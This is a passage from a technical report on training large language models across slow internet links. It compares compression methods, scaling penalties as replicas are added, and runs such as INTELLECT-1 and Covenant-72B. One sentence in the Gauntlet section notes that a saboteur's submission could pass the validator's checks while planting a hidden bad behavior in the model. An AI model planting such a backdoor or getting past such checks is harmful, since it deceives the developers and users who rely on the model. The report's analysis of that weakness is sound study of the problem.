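Sarfi and colleagues compared methods on a 512-million-parameter model, using 10 billion tokens, eight replicas and H = 15. Each total below is the size of one exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of values sent | Data per exchange | Exchanges | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
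| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while sending almost 900 times less data. But sites that synchronize less often have to send more each time. With 100 local steps between synchronizations (H = 100), sending 64 of every 4,096 values gave a loss of 3.02, worse than DiLoCo's 2.87. SparseLoCo had to send 512 of every 4,096 values to do slightly better than DiLoCo, and the compression factor was then only 18.

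The 146-fold compression and H = 100 therefore do not combine well, and the utilization figures above are too high. Covenant-72B synchronized every 30 steps. With H = 30, the 10-billion-parameter model would compute for about 11 minutes per round, and eight sites at 100 Mbit/s would reach about 82% utilization.

The largest model in a controlled comparison had 2 billion parameters. With 16 replicas and H = 50, its loss was 2.36 under SparseLoCo, 2.37 under DiLoCo and 2.34 under data parallelism. In a simulation, SparseLoCo could train a 70-billion-parameter model at over 95% utilization on 1 Gbit/s links. Covenant-72B shows that the method runs at about that size, but nobody trained the same model on the same data in a single data center, so how much quality the method loses is unknown.

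Sarfi and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks (experts) and only a few process any given token. The model had 645 million parameters, of which 273 million were active for each token. SparseLoCo's loss was 2.741, compared with 2.739 for data parallelism and 2.803 for DiLoCo. This is encouraging, but the model was tiny, and mixture-of-experts models are harder to train over slow links because traffic depends on all the parameters while computing time depends only on the active ones. A site therefore has less computing time in which to send the same amount of data.

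### DeMo and MuLoCo

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), from the startup Nous Research and academic partners, compresses what the sites send but still has them communicate at every step. It transforms the optimizer's momentum with a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses to compress images, and then applies top-k. Each site subtracts what it has sent from its own momentum, so the momentum also serves as the record for error feedback and no extra memory is needed.

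Peng and colleagues used DeMo to train a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With one setting, each chip sent 55 megabytes per step instead of 2,417, and the model scored slightly higher than the conventionally trained one on all three benchmarks. All these runs used a group of 64 H100s, so they measured how much data DeMo sends but not how well it works over slow links. In Sarfi and colleagues' comparison, the best DeMo run had a loss of 2.83 and sent 24 gigabytes in total, which was more than SparseLoCo sent but less than DiLoCo did.

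*MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes a different part of DiLoCo. It replaces the inner optimizer, AdamW, with Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales the update to each weight matrix so that no single direction dominates. The change is mainly meant to address DiLoCo's loss of quality when more replicas join. According to a summary written for the machine learning conference ICML, Muon's updates have a more consistent shape across replicas, and MuLoCo produces better models than DiLoCo at several sizes.

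### Averaging without all the sites

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo combine changes from all sites in every round, so a slow or broken connection can delay the other sites. Gossip averaging removes the need to combine changes from all sites in each round. In a simple version, the sites form random pairs each round, and each pair averages its values.

Suppose four sites hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for some parameter, and sites average their values in pairs. If the site with 1 pairs with the site with 5, and 3 with 7, two sites end up with 3 and two with 5. In the next round, new pairs may bring all four to 4, the true average. With M sites, one round of random pairing reduces the expected squared distance from the average to (M − 2) / (2 × (M − 1)) of its previous value, or 43% for eight sites.

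Factored Gossip DiLoCo, the method of Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, has two averaging steps. Mix1, the background averaging from the previous section, works on the sites' parameters. Mix2 averages their latest pseudo-gradients while they wait. If z_i(t) stands for site i's parameters at the start of round t, then:

x_i(t) = Mix1(z_i(t))

z_i(t+1) = outer step from x_i(t), using Mix2(Δ_i(t))

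At each averaging step, a developer can average across all sites, average only within pairs of sites, or skip the step. The table shows how these options performed in the group's test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight sites and H = 100. The utilization figures are again simulated.

| Mix1 | Mix2 (sites wait) | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens | Utilization at 100 Mbit/s | Utilization at 200 Mbit/s |
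|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All sites (ordinary DiLoCo) | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| All sites | Pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |
| Pairs | Pairs | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| All sites | None | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |

Only the version that uses pairs for both steps avoids global averaging entirely. It closely resembles NoLoCo, which Kolehmainen and colleagues published in 2025. When the group simulated a 5% failure rate for exchanges, this version lost no utilization, whereas DiLoCo had to restart its averaging. But it may not suit large numbers of sites. With the same total batch size, its perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 0.7 points worse than DiLoCo's with eight sites and 2.3 points worse with 16. The group sent all numbers uncompressed, though it expects gossip to work with compression too.

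### When the model does not fit at one site

All these methods need a full copy of the model at every site. DiLoCo stores five numbers per parameter, or 20 bytes if each number has 32 bits. A 10-billion-parameter model then takes 200 gigabytes, more than two H100s can hold. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 13 terabytes, which would fill nearly 170 H100s at every site. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty allows in an unregistered cluster could hold a model with about 64 billion parameters.

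Developers can lower these figures by using fewer bits or by moving some data to ordinary computer memory. Covenant-72B used the second method and still required at least eight Nvidia B200 chips from each participant. Adding sites lets a run process more text in the same time, but the model must still fit at the smallest site.

Pipeline parallelism removes this limit by giving each site only some of the layers. The site with the first layers processes a piece of text and sends the results, called activations, to the site with the next layers. After the last layer, gradients pass back through the sites in reverse order. To keep every site busy, the training program divides each batch into many small pieces and sends them through one after another.

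This traffic is harder to reduce than DiLoCo's. Sites cannot save it up for 100 steps, because each needs the previous site's output before it can start on a piece of text. Compression is also riskier because every later layer in the pipeline works with the distorted activations, so errors can build up, whereas in data parallelism the replicas' compression errors partly cancel out when averaged.

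### The square-cube argument

In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) argued that pipelines should suit slow links better as models grow. In their simplified model, each stage multiplies two n × n matrices and sends the result to the next stage. The multiplication takes on the order of n^3 operations, but the result has only n^2 numbers, a relationship they named the square-cube law. Doubling n means eight times as much computing but only four times as much data to send, so a link half as fast is enough.

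A rough calculation shows the law's limits. One H100 could hold eight transformer layers, with about 1.6 billion parameters in total and a width of 4,096, the number of values passed between layers for each token. At 40% of its top speed, the chip would process about 41,000 tokens per second. Sending 16 bits per value would require a link of 2.7 Gbit/s in each direction, far more than most home connections provide.

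Layers twice as wide would halve this, but they have four times as many parameters and might not fit on the chip. If the chip held two of the wider layers instead of eight of the original ones, it would do the same amount of computing per token but send and receive twice as much data. The square-cube law therefore helps only if sites have room for larger stages.

SWARM runs a pipeline on unreliable machines. Several machines hold a copy of each group of layers, and each piece of text takes its own route through the machines, with faster ones receiving more work. If a machine drops out, the program sends its work to another with the same layers. Machines can also switch to a group of layers that has too few machines.

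Ryabinin and colleagues tested SWARM on low-power T4 chips in cheap cloud servers that the provider could take back at any time, connected by links that carried less than 200 Mbit/s. The model had 1 billion parameters but reused the same weights in several layers, so it took as much computing as a model with about 13 billion parameters.

### Compressing what passes between layers

Pluralis Research developed a method that compresses this traffic about 100-fold, and calls the resulting models Protocol Models. The method, described in *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), relies on the fact that each transformer layer adds something to its input and passes on the sum. A token's activations at any point are therefore its starting values, E, plus everything the layers so far have added.

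The method restricts the layers' final weight matrices so that all these additions lie in a small set of k directions out of d, where d is the width of the model. Every site knows the directions, which form a matrix U, and can look up the fixed part of E from the token's number. The sender transmits only k numbers per token, and the receiver rebuilds all d:

z = (x − E) × U

x = z × Uᵀ + E

With d = 4,096 and k = 40, the activations shrink by a factor of about 100. The same projection compresses the gradients sent back. In the H100 example, the required link speed would fall from 2.7 Gbit/s to about 27 Mbit/s.

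In principle nothing is lost in transit, but the model itself has less freedom, because its layers can write to only 40 directions instead of 4,096. Ramasinghe and colleagues found no harm from this. Their evidence comes from three experiments:

- **2 billion parameters, simulated 80 Mbit/s links.** Training ran at 592 tokens per second, compared with 36 without compression and 603 on 100 Gbit/s links.
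- **640 million parameters, 12 billion tokens.** Perplexity was 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without.
- **8 billion parameters, real links.** The group spread 64 L4 chips over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, with 60 to 350 Mbit/s between them. Training was as fast as within one region, and 13 times faster than without compression.

Two later papers did find a loss of quality. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) compared the Pluralis method with their own, which learns a separate set of directions for each boundary between sites. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined an adapted version of the Pluralis method with SparseLoCo. Both papers compared models trained on the same number of tokens.

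| Test | Parameters | Compression | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis method, tested by Janson and colleagues | 1 billion | 8× | 14–15% |
| Learned directions, Janson and colleagues | 1 billion | 8× | 1.4–2.0% |
| Adapted method with SparseLoCo, Obeidi and colleagues | 512 million | 8× | 3.8% |
| The same | 1 billion | 8× | 5.9% |
| The same | 512 million | 96× | 8.1% |

These percentages understate the harm because perplexity grows exponentially with loss. In the first row, a 14% higher loss means about 45% higher perplexity.

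The disagreement with Ramasinghe and colleagues remains unresolved. The groups used different data and training settings, and Janson and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. Two of them also worked on the paper by Obeidi and colleagues, so the two critical results are not fully independent. Even so, 100-fold compression with no drop in quality looks doubtful as a general rule. Janson and colleagues' own method also has limits. When they doubled its compression to 16 times, the loss rose by only 2–3%, but average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 44% to about 33%. They did not test models above 1 billion parameters or train over real slow links.

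*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) nevertheless describes decentralized pipeline training as "now well established", citing a public run that used the Pluralis method. That run is evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, but it does not establish how much the compression reduces quality.

Obeidi and colleagues' combination matters most because it affects who could take part in a run. A data center can hold a whole replica of the model, while several small sites split another between them as a pipeline. The replicas then synchronize through SparseLoCo. With eight replicas, half of them in compressed pipelines, the loss rose by 3.3%, a smaller increase than when all eight used compression.

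Extra training can make up for some of this. After 20% more tokens, the mixed group reached a loss of 2.75, close to the uncompressed run's 2.73. These experiments measured only quality. A simulation produced the estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model in four stages could keep its chips busy over 97% of the time on links of 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s.

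## How much quality is lost as sites are added?

Compression and less frequent synchronization make it possible to connect many sites, but for the same total compute, a model trained across many replicas usually ends up worse than one trained in a single data center. The gap widens as replicas are added, and how fast it widens affects whether thousands of small sites could replace one large one.

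### Why replicas drift apart

During a round, each replica updates its parameters using only its own text, so the replicas diverge. Each replica uses some of its steps to learn things the others are also learning, such as common grammar. In data parallelism, a replica's second step would build on what all the replicas had learned in the first. The rest of what a replica learns is specific to the text it read, and averaging the replicas dilutes it.

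In tests of Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the replicas' changes, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It started at about 0.1, stayed close to 0 for much of the training, and ended at about −0.1. The average of k perpendicular changes of equal length is 1/√k as long as each one, which is 35% for eight replicas and 1% for 10,000. Much of what disappears is random noise that the model is better off without, but anything useful that only one replica learned shrinks just as much.

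AdamW causes another problem besides drift. It scales each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so averaging the replicas' steps gives a different result from averaging their gradients first. Suppose an extreme version of AdamW kept only the sign of each gradient. If two replicas had gradients of 3 and −1 for some parameter, data parallelism would average them to 1 and take a full step. Replicas training separately would take full steps in opposite directions, which would cancel out when averaged.

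In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by averaging the replicas after every step, before they could drift apart. They trained a 178-million-parameter model and kept the total batch size fixed as they added replicas. With 64 replicas the loss was 3.157, compared with 2.880 for data parallelism. With 30 steps between synchronizations (H = 30) it was 3.208, so most of the increase occurred without drift, though the comparison is rough because the outer optimizers differed. The cause is probably that each replica computes its gradients from only 1/64 of the batch, which makes them noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) similarly finds, through mathematical analysis of a simplified DiLoCo, that splitting a fixed batch among more workers adds noise.

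### The DiLoCo scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google (2025) fitted scaling laws for DiLoCo. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data parallelism and with one, two, four and eight DiLoCo replicas. Every run used H = 30 and about 20 tokens per parameter. The replicas split each batch between them, so adding replicas did not add compute. For each combination of model size and training method, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then used the fitted laws to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

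The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than data parallelism's.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
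| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo with two replicas beat ordinary data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. The benefit comes from DiLoCo's outer optimizer rather than from splitting up the run, because a single replica, which saves no communication, beat data-parallel training at every size. A developer with one data center can use the outer optimizer too. Compared with a single replica, two replicas did equally well at 10 billion parameters, and eight replicas had a 1.5% higher loss at 2.4 billion.

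One of the fitted laws covers model size and replicas together:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. Each doubling of M raises the loss by 0.8%. The formula applies this percentage to every model size, although in the table the increase gets smaller as models grow. Charles and colleagues found that a formula without this restriction predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter results better, with an average error of about 0.25% instead of 0.44%.

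### From 8 replicas to 10,000

A 1% higher loss sounds harmless, but lowering the loss by 1% takes a lot of compute. According to the formula above, going from one replica to eight raises the loss by 2.4%. To undo this, a developer would need a model 1.28 times larger, trained on 1.28 times more text, which takes about 1.6 times the compute. Epoch AI puts the factor at 1.5 and extends it to 10,000 nodes, each with its own replica. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the cost would be

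1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

times the compute of a centralized run of the same quality. Using the formula's own factor of 1.6, the answer would be about 9.

Epoch AI calls this estimate naive. Charles and colleagues tested a single eightfold increase in replicas, and the estimate assumes that each of the next 3.4 eightfold increases would reduce quality by as much. It extrapolates to 1,250 times the largest number of replicas they tested.

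Later experiments suggest that the extra compute needed for each eightfold increase in replicas is not a constant factor. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* tested up to 128 replicas, again with a fixed total batch. For a model with 178 million parameters, going from one replica to two raised the loss by 0.5%, while going from 64 to 128 raised it by 5%. With 64 replicas, a model with 512 million parameters reached a loss of 2.863. A model with 178 million parameters reached 2.869 on a single replica with about an eighth of the compute. Training with 64 replicas therefore took about 8 times as much compute to reach a similar loss, while Epoch AI's rule would predict 1.5², or 2.25 times as much.

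For ordinary DiLoCo on small models, a factor of 6 for 10,000 replicas is far too low. A very large run should do better because it would have a bigger model and a bigger batch to divide among the replicas. In the 64-replica test, each replica had only about 16 short passages of text per step.

A better inner optimizer also reduces the penalty. Belilovsky and colleagues compared several on a 512-million-parameter model with H = 30. MuLoCo uses Muon. SOAP and SPlus spread the noise more evenly than Muon does, so that it does not accumulate in a few directions where small errors do great harm.

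| Inner optimizer | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 96 replicas | Increase at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | 2% |

With SPlus, training with 96 replicas takes only about 1.6 times the compute, judging by how much the loss fell between the group's two model sizes. But a centralized developer would choose SOAP, and the factor compared with SOAP is about 2.4. SOAP and SPlus also use more memory, which small sites lack.

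Methods that overlap communication with computation can lose more quality as sites are added. In a test by Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, going from two replicas to 16 raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.94 to 3.14, while Eager DiLoCo's rose from 2.95 to 3.45. The loss of their method, LACCO, stayed within 1% of DiLoCo's throughout.

A project with 10,000 sites could have only 1,000 replicas if each group of ten sites shared one as a pipeline. Epoch AI's rule would then give a factor of about 4.

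### The limit on batch size

The experiments above divided a fixed amount of work among more replicas. A project would recruit more sites to do more work in the same time, so each site would process a full batch of its own. The total batch then grows with the number of sites, and at some point a larger batch stops helping.

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient. While the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, so twice as many chips finish in half the time. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines the critical batch size as roughly the largest batch for which this holds. Beyond it, the gradient is already accurate enough, so most of the additional text is wasted.

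In the original DiLoCo experiments, adding sites and their compute improved quality only slightly. Douillard and colleagues measured a perplexity of 14.96 with 64 replicas, 0.4% lower than with eight. Each replica took the same number of steps, so the 64 replicas used eight times as much compute.

DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data parallelism, which lost quality quickly as the batch grew in the Google experiments. But the best batch size grows more slowly than the number of replicas, M. Charles and colleagues found that it rises with M^0.34, so eight replicas together can use a batch about twice as large as one replica can, and each gets a quarter as much text per step. If this relationship held up to 10,000 replicas, the best batch would be 23 times larger than for one replica, and each replica's share would be more than 400 times smaller than that single replica's batch.

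Larger models and longer runs can use larger batches. Epoch AI's example of a DeepSeek-V3-sized run has batches of 63 million tokens. If 10,000 sites split a batch, each gets 6,300 tokens, about three passages of the length that Charles and colleagues used. So little text could hardly keep a site with many chips busy. Better optimizers allow somewhat larger batches. Thérien and colleagues found that MuLoCo's critical batch size was two to four times DiLoCo's for a model with 3.1 billion parameters.

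### The memory limit of small sites

The model in a DiLoCo run has to fit at the smallest site, so compute beyond a certain amount can only be used to train it on more text.

The Chinchilla rule, which goes back to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, gives the best balance between the two as about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute is then

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N².

At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the best model has about 290 billion parameters and trains on 5.8 trillion tokens. DiLoCo needs 20 bytes per parameter, or 5.8 terabytes at every site, which would fill the memory of more than 70 H100s.

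Suppose the sites have only 18 H100s each, enough for a model of about 70 billion parameters. To use 10^25 FLOP, they would have to train it on 24 trillion tokens, or 340 per parameter. Training far beyond the Chinchilla ratio is called overtraining. Developers often do it on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run, but a model of fixed size learns less and less from additional text.

Overtraining does not seem to hurt DiLoCo more than it hurts data parallelism. Charles and colleagues tried up to 320 tokens per parameter with up to four replicas, and DiLoCo's performance relative to data parallelism did not worsen. Small sites are at a disadvantage because they have to overtrain, whereas a large data center can train a bigger model instead.

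This disadvantage grows quickly with compute. At 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, the best model would have about 900 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would need 240 trillion tokens, and Thérien and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 300 trillion exist. More memory would help, but according to Kryś and colleagues, fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

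Mixture-of-experts models make the limit tighter, because they need memory for all their parameters but compute for only the active ones. If one parameter in ten is active, a site with room for 70 billion parameters uses only 7 billion per token. Using up 10^25 FLOP would then take 240 trillion tokens instead of 24 trillion. A site with little memory but plenty of computing time gets more out of a dense model, in which every parameter is active. A data center with plenty of memory can use a mixture-of-experts design to train a larger model with the same compute per token. Small sites can do this only by splitting the experts or layers among themselves, which adds traffic between them.

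### Do larger models suffer less?

Most of the evidence suggests that the penalty for adding replicas shrinks as models grow. If this continues, the small experiments above overstate the penalty for large runs. In the Google experiments, the penalty with eight replicas fell from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. Thérien and colleagues trained a 15-billion-parameter model with MuLoCo and found that 16 replicas performed nearly as well as one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that eight replicas matched data parallelism at up to 9 billion parameters.

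With 64 replicas, too, Belilovsky and colleagues saw the penalty shrink as the model grew from 178 million to 512 million parameters. It fell from 11% to 9% with AdamW and from 3% to 1% with SPlus. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's total batch, which was four times as big and so made each replica's gradients less noisy.

In the Google results, the penalty with four replicas stopped shrinking and stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters. This may be because the group did not tune the settings of the two largest models individually, or the penalty may level off as models grow.

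It is less clear whether larger models cope better with infrequent synchronization. Charles and colleagues found that they do, for intervals of up to 300 steps. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite at intervals of 1,000 steps, though in short runs. Both findings can be true, since neither group tested the other's range on comparable runs.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and models that perform similarly at that stage may differ after later ones. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), a small chatbot model trained with DiLoCo matched one trained with data parallelism in pre-training loss but did worse after the later stages that teach a model to hold conversations. Switching to ordinary training for those stages did not fix the problem. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, by contrast, found no harm to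 later training.

The claim that larger models lose less quality is fairly well supported for up to about 16 replicas. For hundreds of replicas, the evidence comes from models with at most 512 million parameters, and there is none for thousands. Even the 15-billion-parameter test used only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the EU's threshold.

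## What have pre-training runs over the internet achieved?

Since 2024, developers have trained over the internet at least five models with more than 7 billion parameters. The largest with published results, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and performs about as well as good open models from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors used data-center servers, and the model incorporated work from at most 20 contributors at a time.

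The table lists the four runs with the most public detail. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured the compute.

| Model | Training period | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | October–November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Approved participants |
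| Consilience 40B | From 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Announced March 2026 | 73 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Anyone with a suitable graphics card |

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days with chips from 30 companies and individuals. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the run began with four servers of eight H100s each and grew to 14, for a peak of 112 H100s. The servers were in at most eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia, connected by links of 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s. Arcee AI, a startup that took part, said it contributed 8,200 H100-hours, about what one eight-chip server provides in 42 days.

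Each server held a full copy of the model. The 100 training steps between synchronizations took 38 minutes wherever the servers were, but the time needed to synchronize depended heavily on the distance between them.

| Location of the servers | Median time to synchronize | Compute utilization | Share of the chips' top speed achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication, for comparison | None | 100% | 43.3% |
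| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The servers passed their pseudo-gradients around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange. Fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the connections and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Even so, some exchanges across three continents took twice the median time.

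The run could lose one server at a time without much trouble. If a server sent no signal for six seconds, the others continued without it. But when four of 12 servers dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. Whenever a new server joined, all the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. The utilization figures leave out these pauses. They mattered little because new servers arrived only every few days, but they would make this method unworkable for a network with hundreds of short-term volunteers.

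INTELLECT-1 was mediocre for its size. Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with older models trained on similar amounts of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, it scored 37.5%, between Meta's LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%), which were also trained on a trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 72.3%, below both LLaMA-7B (78.2%) and LLaMA-13B (81.1%). Arcee AI judged INTELLECT-1 to be about a year behind the best models of its size.

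We can't tell from these scores how much DiLoCo reduced quality, because the models had trained on different data. The LessWrong post *INTELLECT-1 Release: The First Globally Trained 10B Parameter Model* points out that nobody trained the same model in a single cluster for comparison. The best available evidence is an earlier Prime Intellect test with 1.1 billion parameters, in which four servers that synchronized every 125 steps needed 20% more compute to match a model trained in one cluster.

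Epoch AI made a rougher comparison based on compute. On its index of overall capability, INTELLECT-1 would score about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a Chinese model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. This suggests that Prime Intellect achieved a typical level of capability for the compute it used, though INTELLECT-1 is a much larger model and so costs more to run.

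The chat version of INTELLECT-1 did better, scoring 49.9% on MMLU. But its developers fine-tuned it partly on the outputs of Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger model that Meta had trained in a data center, so the gain is not evidence for training over the internet.

### Consilience 40B

Nous Research trained Consilience 40B, a larger model than INTELLECT-1, on its Psyche network with the DeMo optimizer. Lidin and colleagues, who trained Covenant-72B, tested a checkpoint from Consilience's first run. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their benchmarks despite using about five times as much training compute.

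That is a poor result, but it is weak evidence against DeMo. Lidin and colleagues described the run as ongoing, and a model often improves sharply near the end of training, when developers lower the learning rate and switch to better data. The training text also included many languages and a lot of code, while the benchmarks are in English.

The size of the Consilience run is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Covenant-72B used. Consilience would have needed about 2.5 trillion tokens to reach that figure, twice as many as Lidin and colleagues report.

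### Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose who could take part in their runs, but Covenant AI let anyone join its Covenant-72B run without approval. Participants joined through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays them in cryptocurrency for computing work. Each participant, or peer, held a full copy of the model on at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips one generation newer than the H100.

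On average, 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and the submissions of 16.9 went into the model. The limit was 20. At least 70 different peers contributed at some point. Twenty peers with eight B200s each have 160 chips, or roughly 360 H100-equivalents, which a single medium-sized data center could easily hold. (Peers may also have rented servers in the same building, so 20 peers need not mean 20 sites.)

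The run took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or 91 days. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* (2026), an announcement by a rival developer, estimates that a Covenant peer costs about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can join a network at that price. A peer that stayed for the whole run would have paid about $109,000, and 24.4 peers would have paid about $2.7 million. That total is cheap for a company but far more than a hobbyist could afford.

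### How Gauntlet scores strangers' work

Open participation creates a problem that INTELLECT-1 mostly avoided. A peer can submit random numbers or another peer's work and still hope to collect the reward, and a hostile one can try to ruin the model. Covenant AI's defense is a scoring system called Gauntlet, which runs on a machine called the validator. In each round:

1. Every peer trains on text that the system has assigned to it, then uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient to online storage.
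2. The validator runs quick checks on all peers, for example whether each one is still active and has an up-to-date copy of the model.
3. For a sample of peers, the validator measures the model's loss on a little text before and after applying the peer's changes. The more the loss falls, the higher the score.
4. It repeats this test on text assigned to the peer and on other text. If the changes help more with the other text, the peer gets a negative score.
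5. The validator combines these results with a ranking from earlier rounds and selects up to 20 submissions. All peers download these and apply the same update.

Suppose the loss starts at 2.50 on both kinds of text, and a peer's changes lower it to 2.48 on the assigned text and 2.49 on the other text. An honest peer's changes should lower the loss more on the assigned text, because a model improves most on the text it was just trained on. A peer that copied someone else's submission has not trained on its own assigned text, so its changes would tend not to show this difference.

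Before averaging, the peers also rescale each submission relative to the median size, so that nobody can dominate the update by sending huge numbers.

Gauntlet worked well enough for the run to finish with a good model, which is meaningful evidence for the system because the peers were strangers with money at stake. It is less clear how Gauntlet would handle a skilled saboteur, since a submission that lowered the loss on ordinary text while also teaching the model a hidden bad behavior could pass all these tests.

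The run was also less decentralized than its open membership suggests. The validator decided whose work counted, and the peers exchanged files through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Covenant AI's researchers also adjusted the training during the run. When fewer peers than expected took part, the researchers kept the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. Later, when progress stalled, they cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

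### What 94.5% utilization leaves out

Lidin and colleagues gave peers 20 minutes to compute in each round and measured an average of 70 seconds for everything else, so compute utilization was 94.5%. INTELLECT-1 reached 83% across three continents with a model one-seventh the size. Much of the improvement came from SparseLoCo's compression.

Despite the high utilization, the chips averaged well below their top speed. In each round, a peer processed 30 batches of 192 passages with 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens. For a 73-billion-parameter model, this takes about 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Doing that in 20 minutes on eight B200s requires only about a quarter of their top speed, while INTELLECT-1's H100s achieved 36% to 41% of theirs. Because the 20-minute window was fixed, some peers may have finished early and waited. The utilization figure also doesn't account for the work that the validator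 discarded, which was nearly a third of all submissions.

By the same arithmetic, the peers whose work counted supplied about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second in total. In December 2025, Epoch AI credited the network with 9 × 10^17, more than ten times as much. That figure cannot be right for a run of this size because it exceeds the theoretical top speed of 160 B200s.

The reported exchange time of 70 seconds also does not fit the stated limits on connection speed, which imply about 12 minutes. Lidin and colleagues give these limits per "node" without defining the term. If a node were a single chip, a peer with eight chips would have 880 Mbit/s up and 4 Gbit/s down. Uploading one message would then take 18 seconds and downloading 19 others about 75 seconds, which is close to the reported time.

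The same mismatch appears in a smaller run that Lidin and colleagues cite for comparison, which had 15 peers and an 8-billion-parameter model. The stated limits were the same and imply about 65 seconds per exchange, but the reported time was 12 seconds. With connections eight times faster, an exchange would take about eight seconds. Both runs could therefore be explained by a limit that applied to each chip, or by a confusion of megabits with megabytes. In either case, downloading 19 messages in 70 seconds, as in the larger run, requires about 4 Gbit/s, which is common in data centers but rare in homes.

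### Covenant-72B's scores

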